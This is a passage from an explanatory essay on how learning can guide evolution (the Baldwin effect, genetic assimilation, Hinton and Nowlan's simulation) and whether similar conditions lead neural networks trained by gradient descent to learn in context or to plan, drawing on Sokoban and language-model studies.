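Some of the early rise occurred because Waddington heated only pupae of the most sensitive age from generation 5 onward. He could not easily explain why the defect became more common again in the line bred from normal flies.

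In each generation he also left some pupae of the first line unheated. Affected flies first appeared among these in generation 14 and made up 1–2% of them by generation 16. He bred four lines from the affected flies, in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at an ordinary 25°C.

*Evolution of genetic assimilation* explains the result with a threshold. Suppose the defect appears when a fly produces enough of some substance, and that heat lowers the amount needed. In invented units, flies produce 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4 normally but 0.4 after heating. The defect then appears in 34% of heated flies and about one in 30,000 unheated flies. If selection raises the average to 1.8, it appears in 92% of heated flies and 1.4% of unheated flies, close to what Waddington saw around generation 16. At an average of 5, most flies have the defect without heat.

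Crosses between the lines showed that many genes contributed. Waddington thought the founding flies already carried the necessary variation, because the response to selection began at once. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues, 2025) supports him with an experiment on extra wing veins. A genetically mixed population assimilated the trait from the eighth generation, mainly through gene variants it already had. Of four inbred lines with much less variation, one assimilated it, one never did, and two died out under the heat treatment. A repeat of Waddington's work, described on the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, found that new mutations can contribute too.

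Sabarís and colleagues also bred flies for extra veins without heating them, and the trait still evolved. Selection can therefore sometimes produce the same result without the response to heat, as long as a few flies develop extra veins under normal conditions.

These experiments are good evidence that assimilation can happen, but the flies learned nothing, and the experimenters chose traits that were of no use to the flies. Learning, by contrast, tends to find useful responses, so it could direct selection towards them.

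### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated this possibility in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of all 20 has any value. A gene for each connection makes it right, wrong or open to learning. An organism with open connections tries random settings for them, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right arrangement. Its offspring inherit its genes but not the settings it learned.

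If each gene is equally likely to be right or wrong, a random organism has a one in $2^{20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all twenty connections right. An organism with nineteen correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot favour organisms that are closer to the solution.

Hinton and Nowlan's first generation had 1,000 organisms, with each gene open half the time, right a quarter of the time and wrong a quarter of the time. The chance that an organism has no wrong gene is

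$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

so about three organisms in the first generation can find the solution at all. One with ten open connections needs about 1,000 guesses on average, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and has a 62% chance of succeeding in time. But organisms without wrong genes have 13 open connections on average, which takes about 10,000 guesses. Overall, roughly one organism in 1,800 succeeds at the start, which is rare but far better than one in a million.

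An organism that succeeds on trial $i$ has a fitness of

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the average fitness of organisms that have no wrong genes:

| Open connections | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 14 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
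| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually as an organism's genes get closer to the solution. An organism with eight connections left open to learning does much better than one with twelve because it finds the solution sooner, so selection can favour it even though neither was born with the solution. Wrong genes disappeared within about 50 generations, and right genes replaced many of the open ones.

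Hinton and Nowlan distinguish this benefit of learning from the usual one, which is coping with unpredictable surroundings. In their simulation the solution never changes, but it is hard for selection to find, and learning makes the instinct easier to evolve. The organisms must already have evolved the ability to recognise the solution when they hit on it.

### Why some connections stay open

The simulated organisms never became fully instinctive. Hinton and Nowlan's graph levels off with about 45% of genes still open. They attributed this to weak selection, since an organism with only a few open connections needs only a few guesses to set them. Replacing the last open gene with a right one raises fitness by only 0.19%, by Harvey's figures.

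Harvey found that chance also mattered. In his 20 runs of the simulation, each lasting 500 generations, between 6% and 20% of genes were still open at the end. The first organism to do well has up to 20 times the fitness of the rest, so within about ten generations half or more of the population's genes can come from it. Any of its genes that happen to be open spread along with the useful ones.

After that, random variation in who leaves offspring can outweigh selection. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 organisms still have an open gene at the last position. The 0.19% advantage reduces that number by about 0.4 in one generation, while chance typically raises or lowers it by 14. In 19 of Harvey's runs, at least one position was open in every organism by the end. Without mutation, selection can no longer change such a position.

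If animals still learn a behaviour in a stable environment, that is therefore weak evidence that learning it has an advantage over instinct. The behaviour may be so easy to learn that selection for an instinctive version is weak.

### Costly learning and hidden differences

Mayley treats the cost of learning as the force that drives assimilation. If an animal with an inborn behaviour $I$ learns a better behaviour $J$, its fitness is

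$$F = f(J) - C(I, J)$$

where $f(J)$ is the fitness of an animal born with $J$ and $C(I, J)$ is the cost of getting from $I$ to $J$. The cost includes energy, wasted time and harmful mistakes. At first, selection favours animals that can learn $J$ at all. Once all of them can, it favours those born closer to $J$, because they have less to learn.

Suppose opening a nut takes ten movements, and the skill adds 100 units of fitness. If learning each movement subtracts 2 units, a bird that learns all ten gains 80. A bird born with one of them gains 82, one born with two gains 84, and so on up to 100, so each step towards instinct increases fitness. If learning each movement subtracts only 0.01 units, the first step raises the gain from 99.90 to 99.91, too little for selection to act on in a small population. If it subtracts 12 units, learning all ten subtracts more than the skill adds. Assimilation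 is therefore most likely when learning removes much of the skill's benefit but not all of it.

Mayley adds that selection, which acts by changing genes, can make a learned behaviour instinctive only if small steps towards that behaviour correspond to small genetic changes. They may not, because two animals that behave almost alike may have very different genes. The information funnel makes this correspondence doubtful for complicated skills.

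Learning can also slow genetic change by reducing differences in fitness between animals. Suppose two birds gain 4 and 6 units by instinct, so the second has a 50% advantage. If learning adds 4 units to each, they gain 8 and 10, and the advantage falls to 25%. If both learn well enough to gain 10, the advantage disappears, and selection can no longer favour the better instinct. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning instead increased the differences in fitness. Nearly all the organisms would have had the same fitness without it, but learning gave an advantage to those closer to the solution.

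Whether plasticity speeds up or slows evolution depends on how fitness changes with distance from the best trait. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which plasticity slowed evolution when fitness followed an ordinary bell curve, but could speed it up when fitness followed $\exp(-x^4)$, where $x$ is the distance from the best trait. That curve is flatter at the top and steeper at the sides. The amount of learning also matters. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found that simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount, and slowly with none or too much.

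The way a brain stores what it learns could make assimilation easier. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, evolved networks that had to produce the right output for 20 inputs but practised only ten of them. Every connection contributed to every output, so practice on those ten usually improved performance on the other ten too. These networks evolved good performance faster than networks that could not learn, even when performance was measured before any practice.

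### Was the speed-up an illusion?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved their problem without learning. They also argued that a non-learning organism with the full solution would leave fewer than one equally good descendant on average, because mating would break up its combination of genes.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument is wrong. In the simulation, an offspring takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. If one parent is perfect and the other is random, the offspring is perfect only if every gene from the random parent happens to be right. Averaged over the 19 possible points, the chance is

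$$\rho = \frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{19}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{19}$$

A perfect organism has 20 times the normal fitness, so 20 matings produce about 1.05 perfect offspring. Since either parent in a mating can be the perfect one, each perfect organism in a large population has close to two perfect offspring on average, and perfect organisms can multiply quickly once one appears.

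Non-learners have to wait for a perfect organism to appear. In a population of 1,000, this happens about once in 1,000 generations, and by then the population has often lost the correct version of at least one gene by chance. Santos and colleagues found that non-learners solved the problem in about 17% of runs, taking 174 generations on average when they succeeded. With 10,170 organisms, they almost always succeeded. With 100,000, they took 28 generations on average, similar to Hinton and Nowlan's learners.

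Learning therefore greatly helped a population of 1,000, but Hinton and Nowlan were wrong that selection could not succeed without it. The comparison also depends on the settings. If the network has 30 connections and organisms still get only 1,000 trials, even an arbitrarily large population of learners needs more than 1,000 generations.

A thousand learners with 1,000 trials each can test a million combinations per generation. They do about as well as 100,000 non-learners, which test only 100,000. By this count, ten trials are worth one extra organism. But Hinton and Nowlan also pointed out that a trial takes much less time and energy than producing an organism. Ten attempts at opening a nut certainly take less time and energy than raising another crow. This suggests that learning should help most in species with small populations and long lives, and hardly at all in bacteria.

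Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged in 1987 that the effect is of little interest if selection can already improve fitness gradually through small genetic changes, and that it is difficult to know how often it can.

In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) asked whether learning can change the outcome of evolution as well as its speed. Their simulated foragers lived through alternating seasons, each with more of one of two foods, and getting better at finding one food made them worse at finding the other. When the seasons changed quickly, learners evolved an inborn skill halfway between the two specialities, though none of them learned to be a generalist.

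A made-up calculation shows why. Let the best skill be 0 in one season and 1 in the other, and let the fitness an animal loses by learning be the square of the distance between the skill it is born with and the best one. An animal born at 0 loses nothing in one season and 1 in the other, an average of 0.5. An animal born at 0.5 loses 0.25 in each. So if conditions keep alternating, selection may produce animals born with a good starting point for learning rather than with any of the responses they learn.

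### Evidence in nature

Santos and colleagues saw no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. They discuss dark-eyed juncos, small songbirds that colonized coastal California. Flexible timing of breeding may have helped the birds establish themselves, which fits the first part of Baldwin's proposal. But nobody had shown that the new timing had become inherited, which the proposal also requires.

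Sabarís and colleagues are more positive about genetic assimilation, writing that ample evidence suggests it occurs in nature, although biologists still argue about its importance. The laboratory cases they list include wing veins, bristles and eye colour in flies, and wing colour in butterflies, none of which is a learned behaviour.

Even an apparent case of assimilation can be misleading. *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation* describes an experiment in which nematode worms (*Caenorhabditis remanei*) evolved under heat shocks and seemed to become resistant whether or not they were raised in warmth. Tests with hotter shocks showed that being raised in warmth still made them more resistant. Their plasticity had increased at high temperatures, which could not be seen in a test at a single temperature.

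Comparisons between species are also hard to interpret. Some songbirds must hear their species' song before they can sing it, while others do not. Selection could have turned a learned song into an inborn one, but the inborn song could also have evolved first, or separately. To demonstrate assimilation, researchers would need to show that the ancestors learned the behaviour, that the descendants inherit it, and that the learning helped cause the change.

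Better learning can evolve even in stable conditions, as it did in Mery and Kawecki's flies. The idea that learned behaviour becomes instinct is plausible, and parts of the mechanism are well supported, but the evidence does not establish it as a general rule.

### Could planning become instinct?

The traits in these experiments and models were particular responses. Planning is a procedure that produces different responses to different problems, so selection could make one of those responses instinctive without affecting the procedure. If animals plan their route to a spring that has not moved for thousands of generations, their descendants might evolve an inborn tendency to walk in that direction but still plan their escapes from predators.

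Selection could still remove planning indirectly, because the brain tissue for planning uses energy. Suppose an animal regularly faces 20 problems, planning gains it 2 kJ a day on each, and the tissue uses 10 kJ a day, leaving a net gain of 30 kJ. Each time an inborn response takes over one of the problems, the net gain shrinks by 2 kJ. It reaches zero after 15 problems, and after the sixteenth the animal would do better without the tissue. Conditions would have to settle in most parts of the animal's life for this to happen. Neural networks can also lose in-context learning as training continues, though not necessarily for the same reason.

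Habit could keep selection from replacing planning with instinct. A rat that plans its first few trips through a maze and then follows a routine avoids most of the mistakes and delay. An inborn route would save it little more, so selection for one would be weak, as it was for the last open connections in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Selection could make planning itself instinctive only if animals first had to learn how to plan. By Mayley's argument, this is most likely if learning to plan takes a lot of time or energy and the same procedure is useful in every generation. The procedure could remain useful even in a changeable world, because predicting and comparing outcomes can be useful wherever the food is.

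The genetic path is harder to imagine, because if each brain learns to plan through its own pattern of connections, the genome cannot simply copy the result. Lotem and Halpern propose that selection might instead adjust simpler inherited traits that make planning easier to learn, such as how quickly associations strengthen and fade. Dunlap and Stephens's flies are a modest precedent, since selection changed whether they learned more easily about odours or colours. But the flies learned only simple associations, so it is unclear whether selection could also make planning easier to learn.

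If it did, the animals' development would become more instinctive, but their behaviour would stay just as flexible. They would still be mesa-optimizers because they would still search.

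## Do the biological conditions hold for networks trained by gradient descent?

Most of the conditions that might favour planning in animals have a counterpart in training, but some match much better than others. The table below treats a training step as a generation and a single prompt or game as a lifetime.

| Condition in biology | Nearest counterpart in training | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
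| Variety of situations | Number of different problems in the training data | Good, though it is just as unclear what counts as a different problem |
| Environmental stability | How far the right answer stays the same from one training step to the next | Good, and experimenters can set it exactly |
| Cue reliability | How accurately the prompt or current observation indicates the right answer | Good |
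| Task structure | Whether the network can take in enough of the problem, has enough layers or time to compare options, and suffers from early mistakes | Good for games, less clear for predicting text |
| Running cost | Computing used for each output | Poor, because a network usually uses the same amount whether or not it searches |
| Gradual path to the mechanism | Whether each small change of the weights towards search reduces the error | Fair, because both processes take small steps, but gradient descent has no information funnel |

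### Running cost in a network

Selection can favour a smaller brain because it needs less food, but a smaller circuit doesn't reduce the computation a network uses. Engineers fix the network's size before training, and every input usually goes through all the layers in a forward pass. A circuit that searches therefore uses no more computation than a circuit of the same size that looks up a stored answer.

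The bird that made 40 choices a day did better with habit alone when its extra tissue used 60 kJ a day. If it had to carry the tissue anyway, computing the ten useful answers would gain it 45 kJ, regardless of how much energy the tissue used. Engineers consider running cost when they choose a network's size, but gradient descent then works with that size.

Limited depth still counts against search. A calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how far ahead a network can look in one pass. For example, if looking one move ahead takes four layers, a network with 48 layers can look at most 12 moves ahead. It can examine many paths in parallel, however, because each layer performs many calculations at once. Search also takes up weights that the network could have used to store answers.

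Search does require extra computation when a language model reasons in writing before it answers, because each additional word takes at least one more forward pass. This extra computation works against search during training only if the developers reward shorter answers.

### Learning not to learn

Researchers tested some of the biological theory of learning on networks before anyone had good evidence of planning in them. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when gradient descent produces a network that learns within its lifetime rather than one with a fixed response. They trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, on a two-armed bandit problem.

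One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other, uncertain arm gives rewards that vary around a mean $\mu$, which makes $\mu$ harder to learn. At the start of each lifetime of $T$ pulls, $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and it stays fixed until the lifetime ends. The uncertain arm is better in about 2% of lifetimes when $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, and in about 31% when $\sigma_p$ is 2.

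An agent that tries the uncertain arm $n$ times, and then stays with whichever arm looks better, can expect to earn

$$-n + \mathrm{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after those tries. The $-n$ is the average loss while exploring, and the rest is what the agent earns afterwards. The best $n$ is zero if the uncertain arm is hardly ever better. It is also zero if payments vary so much that the agent would find the answer too late to benefit. An instinct can therefore be best even where the right response differs a lot between lifetimes.

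The trained networks behaved much as the formula prescribes. Some explored and others always took the safe arm, with a sharp boundary between the conditions that led to each. Longer lifetimes made exploring worthwhile in more cases. Lange and Sprekeler then trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary, where exploring was still slightly better. Some learned to explore, but others never tried the uncertain arm. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Gradient descent can therefore settle on a fixed response where learning would do better, much as learning sometimes disappeared too early in Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals.

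In a second task, networks moved around a grid with a small reward in a fixed place and larger ones in places that changed between lifetimes. Networks with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward, while those with long lifetimes explored. Once the exploring networks had found the largest reward, they took a shorter path to it, and when too little time remained to reach it, they went to the small reward instead. Lange and Sprekeler describe this as model-based behaviour, but they did not test whether the networks compared routes internally. A network could behave the same way using a stored response for each combination of place, reward and time.

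### Stability and reliability in transformers

Ku, Griffiths and Chan applied the theory more directly in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (2025). They trained small transformers on two tasks that a network could solve either by in-context learning, using the examples in its prompt, or by in-weights learning, using what it had stored in earlier training steps.

In the sinusoid task, each prompt gives ten points on a wave, and the network has to predict the wave's height at another position. The wave at training step $t$ is

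$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$$

where $A_t$ sets its height and $\phi_t$ shifts it sideways. Stability depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Writing $\theta_t$ for the height and shift together, and $\tilde{\theta}_t$ for a fresh random draw of both, the rule is

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\theta}_t$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every training step has a new wave, and at $\alpha = 1$ the wave never changes. Ku and colleagues added random noise to the ten points to make the prompt less reliable.

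The other task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled images, one of which shows the same character as the image the network must label. Cue reliability $\rho$ is the chance that a label in the prompt is correct, and ranged from 0.5 to 1. A character keeps its hidden label from one step to the next with probability $\gamma$. Here $\alpha = 2\gamma - 1$, so $\alpha = 0$ again means no stability and $\alpha = 1$ complete stability.

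To find out which strategy a network was using, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task. They measured how far its answer was from the one implied by the prompt ($E_{\text{prompt}}$) and from the one implied by the training task ($E_{\text{weights}}$), and calculated a preference score:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{prompt}} + E_{\text{weights}}}$$

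If the errors are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, which means the network relies mainly on the prompt. A score near 0 means it ignores the prompt.

After 50,000 training steps, the results largely agreed with the theory from biology. Stable tasks favoured in-weights learning, and preference for the prompt fell steeply as $\alpha$ approached 1. Reliable cues in volatile tasks favoured in-context learning. In Omniglot, cue reliability mattered most whenever $\alpha$ was below about 0.95.

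A network does not see every character at every step, which helps explain why the threshold is so high. With 128 prompts per step and all characters equally common, the network has to label a given character about once every 13 steps. A label that was correct 13 steps ago is still correct only about 76% of the time at $\alpha = 0.95$, but over 99% of the time at $\alpha = 0.999$. How well stored answers work depends on how much changes between one useful experience with a character and the next, and the time between them is longer for rare characters.

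One result did not fit the biological prediction. When the Omniglot prompts were always correct, networks kept relying on them even if the labels never changed. In this case, $r$ and $f$ are both 1 in the inequality for learning, so any penalty for learning should favor instinct. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning carries almost no ongoing penalty in a transformer, or that memorizing 1,623 labels is too hard to be worthwhile. A network that copies the right label every time also makes almost no errors, so gradient descent does little to store the answers in its weights. The last open connections in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation persisted partly for a similar reason.

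### How in-context learning can disappear

In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that a transformer can learn to use its prompt early in training and later stop doing so. Ku and colleagues found the same pattern in Omniglot when the labels never changed. Their networks first copied labels from the prompt, then gradually came to rely on their weights, which resembles genetic assimilation. In the sinusoid task at $\alpha = 0.8$, networks instead relied on their weights first and learned to use the prompt later, especially when the points had little noise.

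Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. They trained networks in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy, such as a fixed task with useless prompts, and added up the errors over the whole of training. A strategy that a network learns quickly has a lower total. In-context learning had the lower total for Omniglot, where the network only has to match two images and copy a label. In-weights learning had the lower total for the sinusoid task, because storing one wave is easier than working out a new one from ten points. In each task, the strategy with the lower total appeared first.

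They then changed the difficulty of memorization directly by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Seeing every character at least once takes an average of about 12,900 random draws with 1,623 characters but only about 520 with 100, so the smaller set is far easier to memorize. With $\alpha$ at 0.999 and $\rho$ at 0.95, networks with the full set relied on the prompt from the start. Networks with 100 characters first relied on their weights, with preference scores below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

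This is the best evidence in the study because the experimenters themselves changed how difficult learning was. It also supports part of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which adding situations makes stored responses harder to learn but doesn't affect the difficulty of learning a general procedure. In this study, the general procedure was copying from the prompt.

The late switch is harder to explain, because stored labels should have been more accurate than prompts that were wrong 5% of the time. It may have happened because Ku and colleagues reduced the weight changes towards zero during training. Each label still flipped about 25 times in 50,000 steps, and a network corrects a stored label more slowly after each flip as its weight changes get smaller. A population of animals has no such schedule, so the order in which a network adopts strategies may sometimes reflect the engineers'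 settings.

All 819 training runs used small networks and artificial tasks. Ku and colleagues claim only that transformers and evolving populations respond to the same features of their surroundings. They leave open whether the mechanisms are alike.

### Why in-context learning need not be search

A network that does well on Omniglot has to find the matching image and copy its label. It doesn't need to predict what would happen after each answer, so this is closer to the water flea's switch than to planning.

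The sinusoid task looks more like a search for the wave that fits the points best, but a network can avoid searching there too. Any wave of this kind can be written as

$$A\sin(x + \phi) = a\sin x + b\cos x$$

where $a = A\cos\phi$ and $b = A\sin\phi$. Without noise, the height at $x = 0$ is $b$ and the height at $x = \pi/2$ is $a$, so two points give the whole wave. With ten noisy points, the best-fitting $a$ and $b$ come from solving two equations. None of this requires comparing one candidate wave with another.

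A network might instead start with a rough guess and improve it in steps that each reduce the error on the examples. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers do this for some regression problems, and therefore called them mesa-optimizers. The label is defensible if the candidate functions count as options and the error as an objective. But such a network does not choose actions by their consequences, so this behavior is not evidence of planning.

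### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that played the game very well with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its training was model-free, like habit learning.

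The network behaved as though it planned, solving more levels when it had to wait before moving. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network of this design. After training for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, that network solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. The paper counts a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

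They first used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, they scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for the four directions. Probes given only the board scored about 0.4. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

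Bush and colleagues then watched the paths develop. The network extended the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In some levels it began with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one because the obvious route was blocked. When they made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers, its plans became steadily more accurate.

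Finally, they changed the plans. In 200 levels that offered the player a short route and a long one, they altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The network then took that route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. Altering the planned route of a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, but still much more often than random changes.

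This is stronger evidence than researchers have for rats, where disrupting the hippocampus has given mixed results. In a test similar to the emptied cup, Bush and colleagues also made walls appear and disappear during a level, and they show examples in which the network adapted its plan. They selected these examples and give no success rate, but stored values alone would not easily produce this behavior.

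### How it builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the procedure in another network of the same design. They found that 59 of the network's 96 maps of the grid record planned movements. High activity at a square in a "right" map means that a box or the player will move right from there.

Planning starts with a few active squares next to the boxes and targets. Learned connections then extend each path, usually in a straight line and sometimes around a corner. These connections represent where each move leads, which is part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the path and erases it so that another path can replace it. When there are two possible paths for a box, each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque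 and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both paths stayed active.

They also erased what the maps had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 planning maps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Doing the same to 37 planning maps chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of maps erased does not fully explain the difference. They found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately.

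Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. The network they studied represents possible paths and rejects the ones that fail. Its objective is less clear, because training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, yet activity along a path does not reflect the path's length. The network favors short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Part of its objective is therefore in the way the search runs, and only part is in anything like a score. Whether the network counts as an optimizer is arguable if "explicitly represented" is read strictly, but it does count on the looser reading that includes humans.

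Gradient descent produced this search from reward learning, in small steps and without a genome. If a network can make that transition, Lotem and Halpern's idea that planning can grow out of simpler learning is more plausible.

### Which conditions did the training meet?

The Sokoban training was highly varied. A level lasts at most about 120 steps, so 250 million steps allow at least two million attempts, or a little over two per level. Most levels take fewer steps, so the network made more attempts than this, but it still had few chances to learn a routine for any one level.

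The rules never changed, however, which distinguishes this case from those in the theory of learning. Because a push always has the same effect, the network could store a model of the game in its weights and use it on every new level. During a level, it only had to work out what to do, without learning any rules. Varied layouts with stable rules seem well suited to planning, while changing rules would also have required learning.

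Cues were perfect, since the network's input showed the whole Sokoban board and nothing happened by chance. That gave it information from at least as far ahead as any animal could see in Mugan and MacIver's simulation. Mistakes could be permanent, so a good first attempt was valuable. But nothing in Sokoban hunts the player. In Mugan and MacIver's terms, an animal could eventually solve any single level by habit, and planning was useful because the levels kept changing. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' emphasis on variety better than it fits the idea that planning needs an opponent that reacts.

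The network used the same nine layers of calculation before every move, whether it planned or not. It could get more time to plan only by waiting, which lowered its reward. Bush and colleagues subtracted only 0.01 per step, compared with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, but they also discounted future rewards by 3% per step. A five-step wait therefore reduced a later reward by about 14%, since $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. Waiting that long was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of finishing by about a sixth, for example from 80% to 93%, so it would not have been worthwhile on easy levels. Earlier work that Taufeeque and colleagues cite found that such a network often waits before acting, and that its plan changes faster while it waits. Rats at an unfamiliar fork also seem to accept a delay in exchange for more time to plan.

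Some evidence also suggests a gradual path to planning. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. Copies with more accurate internal plans also gained more from extra time to think. This fits a process in which a partly formed plan is already useful, although a correlation across copies does not prove that each small change helped.

The network's design probably made search much easier for gradient descent to find. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every square. Once gradient descent had found a rule for extending a path by one square, the network could use that rule everywhere on the board and repeat it many times. A network with separate weights for each square would have had to learn the rule separately for each one. The genome may also favour short rules of this kind, which would make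 this network more like a brain than most are.

Search did not depend on the exact arrangement of layers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that ran its single layer nine times, which solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and in one that ran nine layers once each, which solved 94.2%. They also have preliminary evidence of planning in a standard image-processing design with 24 blocks of layers. All of these networks were convolutional, and Bush and colleagues still consider it an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

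Neither study varied the conditions one at a time, so the results show that this combination was enough but not which parts were necessary. The obvious experiment is to train the same network on 10, 1,000 and 900,000 levels and look for plans in each case. If only the network trained on 900,000 levels made plans, variety would be a likely cause. Letting the player pull boxes as well as push them would test whether permanent mistakes matter. Biologists can't run experiments like these on the history of a lineage, but with networks this small, the experiments would take fairly little compute.

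### Planning in language models

A language model is also trained on an enormous variety of problems, but its task has a different structure. In the first phase of training, it predicts each next word of a text that somebody else wrote. It always receives the true earlier words, so its wrong predictions never affect the text it sees later. Planning is still useful when the next word depends on a later one.

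Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested a simple case of planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". They say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. Reading the later word from the model's activity is not enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

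Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. In sentences that required "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time. When the researchers switched off the internal features for the planned word after the article, models that had been right did worse on these sentences. When they made those features five times stronger, models that had been wrong improved a lot. Even the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights had part of the mechanism, though it was often inactive when they failed. This suggests that a partial mechanism is possible, as a gradual path requires, but models of different sizes are not stages in the training of one model.

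Longer plans are less common. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line of verse ending in "grab it", represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote the next line to end with it. When the researchers changed that representation, the model wrote a different line. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line around it.

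Other results are also mixed. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication of Lindsey's finding in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares three families of models and finds that information about a coming rhyme becomes easier to read at the line break as models grow. But whether a model uses the information at that point depends on its size and design.

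None of this is as clear an example of search as the Sokoban network. A model that chooses "accountant" and then "an" is working back from a goal, but it can meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition without having compared "accountant" with anything else. A stored association between financial records and accountants could supply the goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the poetry result as some evidence for "a limited form" of trying out alternatives before acting.

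Developers now also train many language models on rewards for whole answers. This is closer to Sokoban, because a bad early step can spoil everything after it. Such a model can plan by writing down several approaches and comparing them, which takes more computing but gets around the limit on depth. Researchers could test whether reward training also produces search inside the forward pass by examining the same model before and after this training. They would need a task in which the most familiar first step leads to a dead end, so that a model that looks ahead would start differently from one relying on stored associations.
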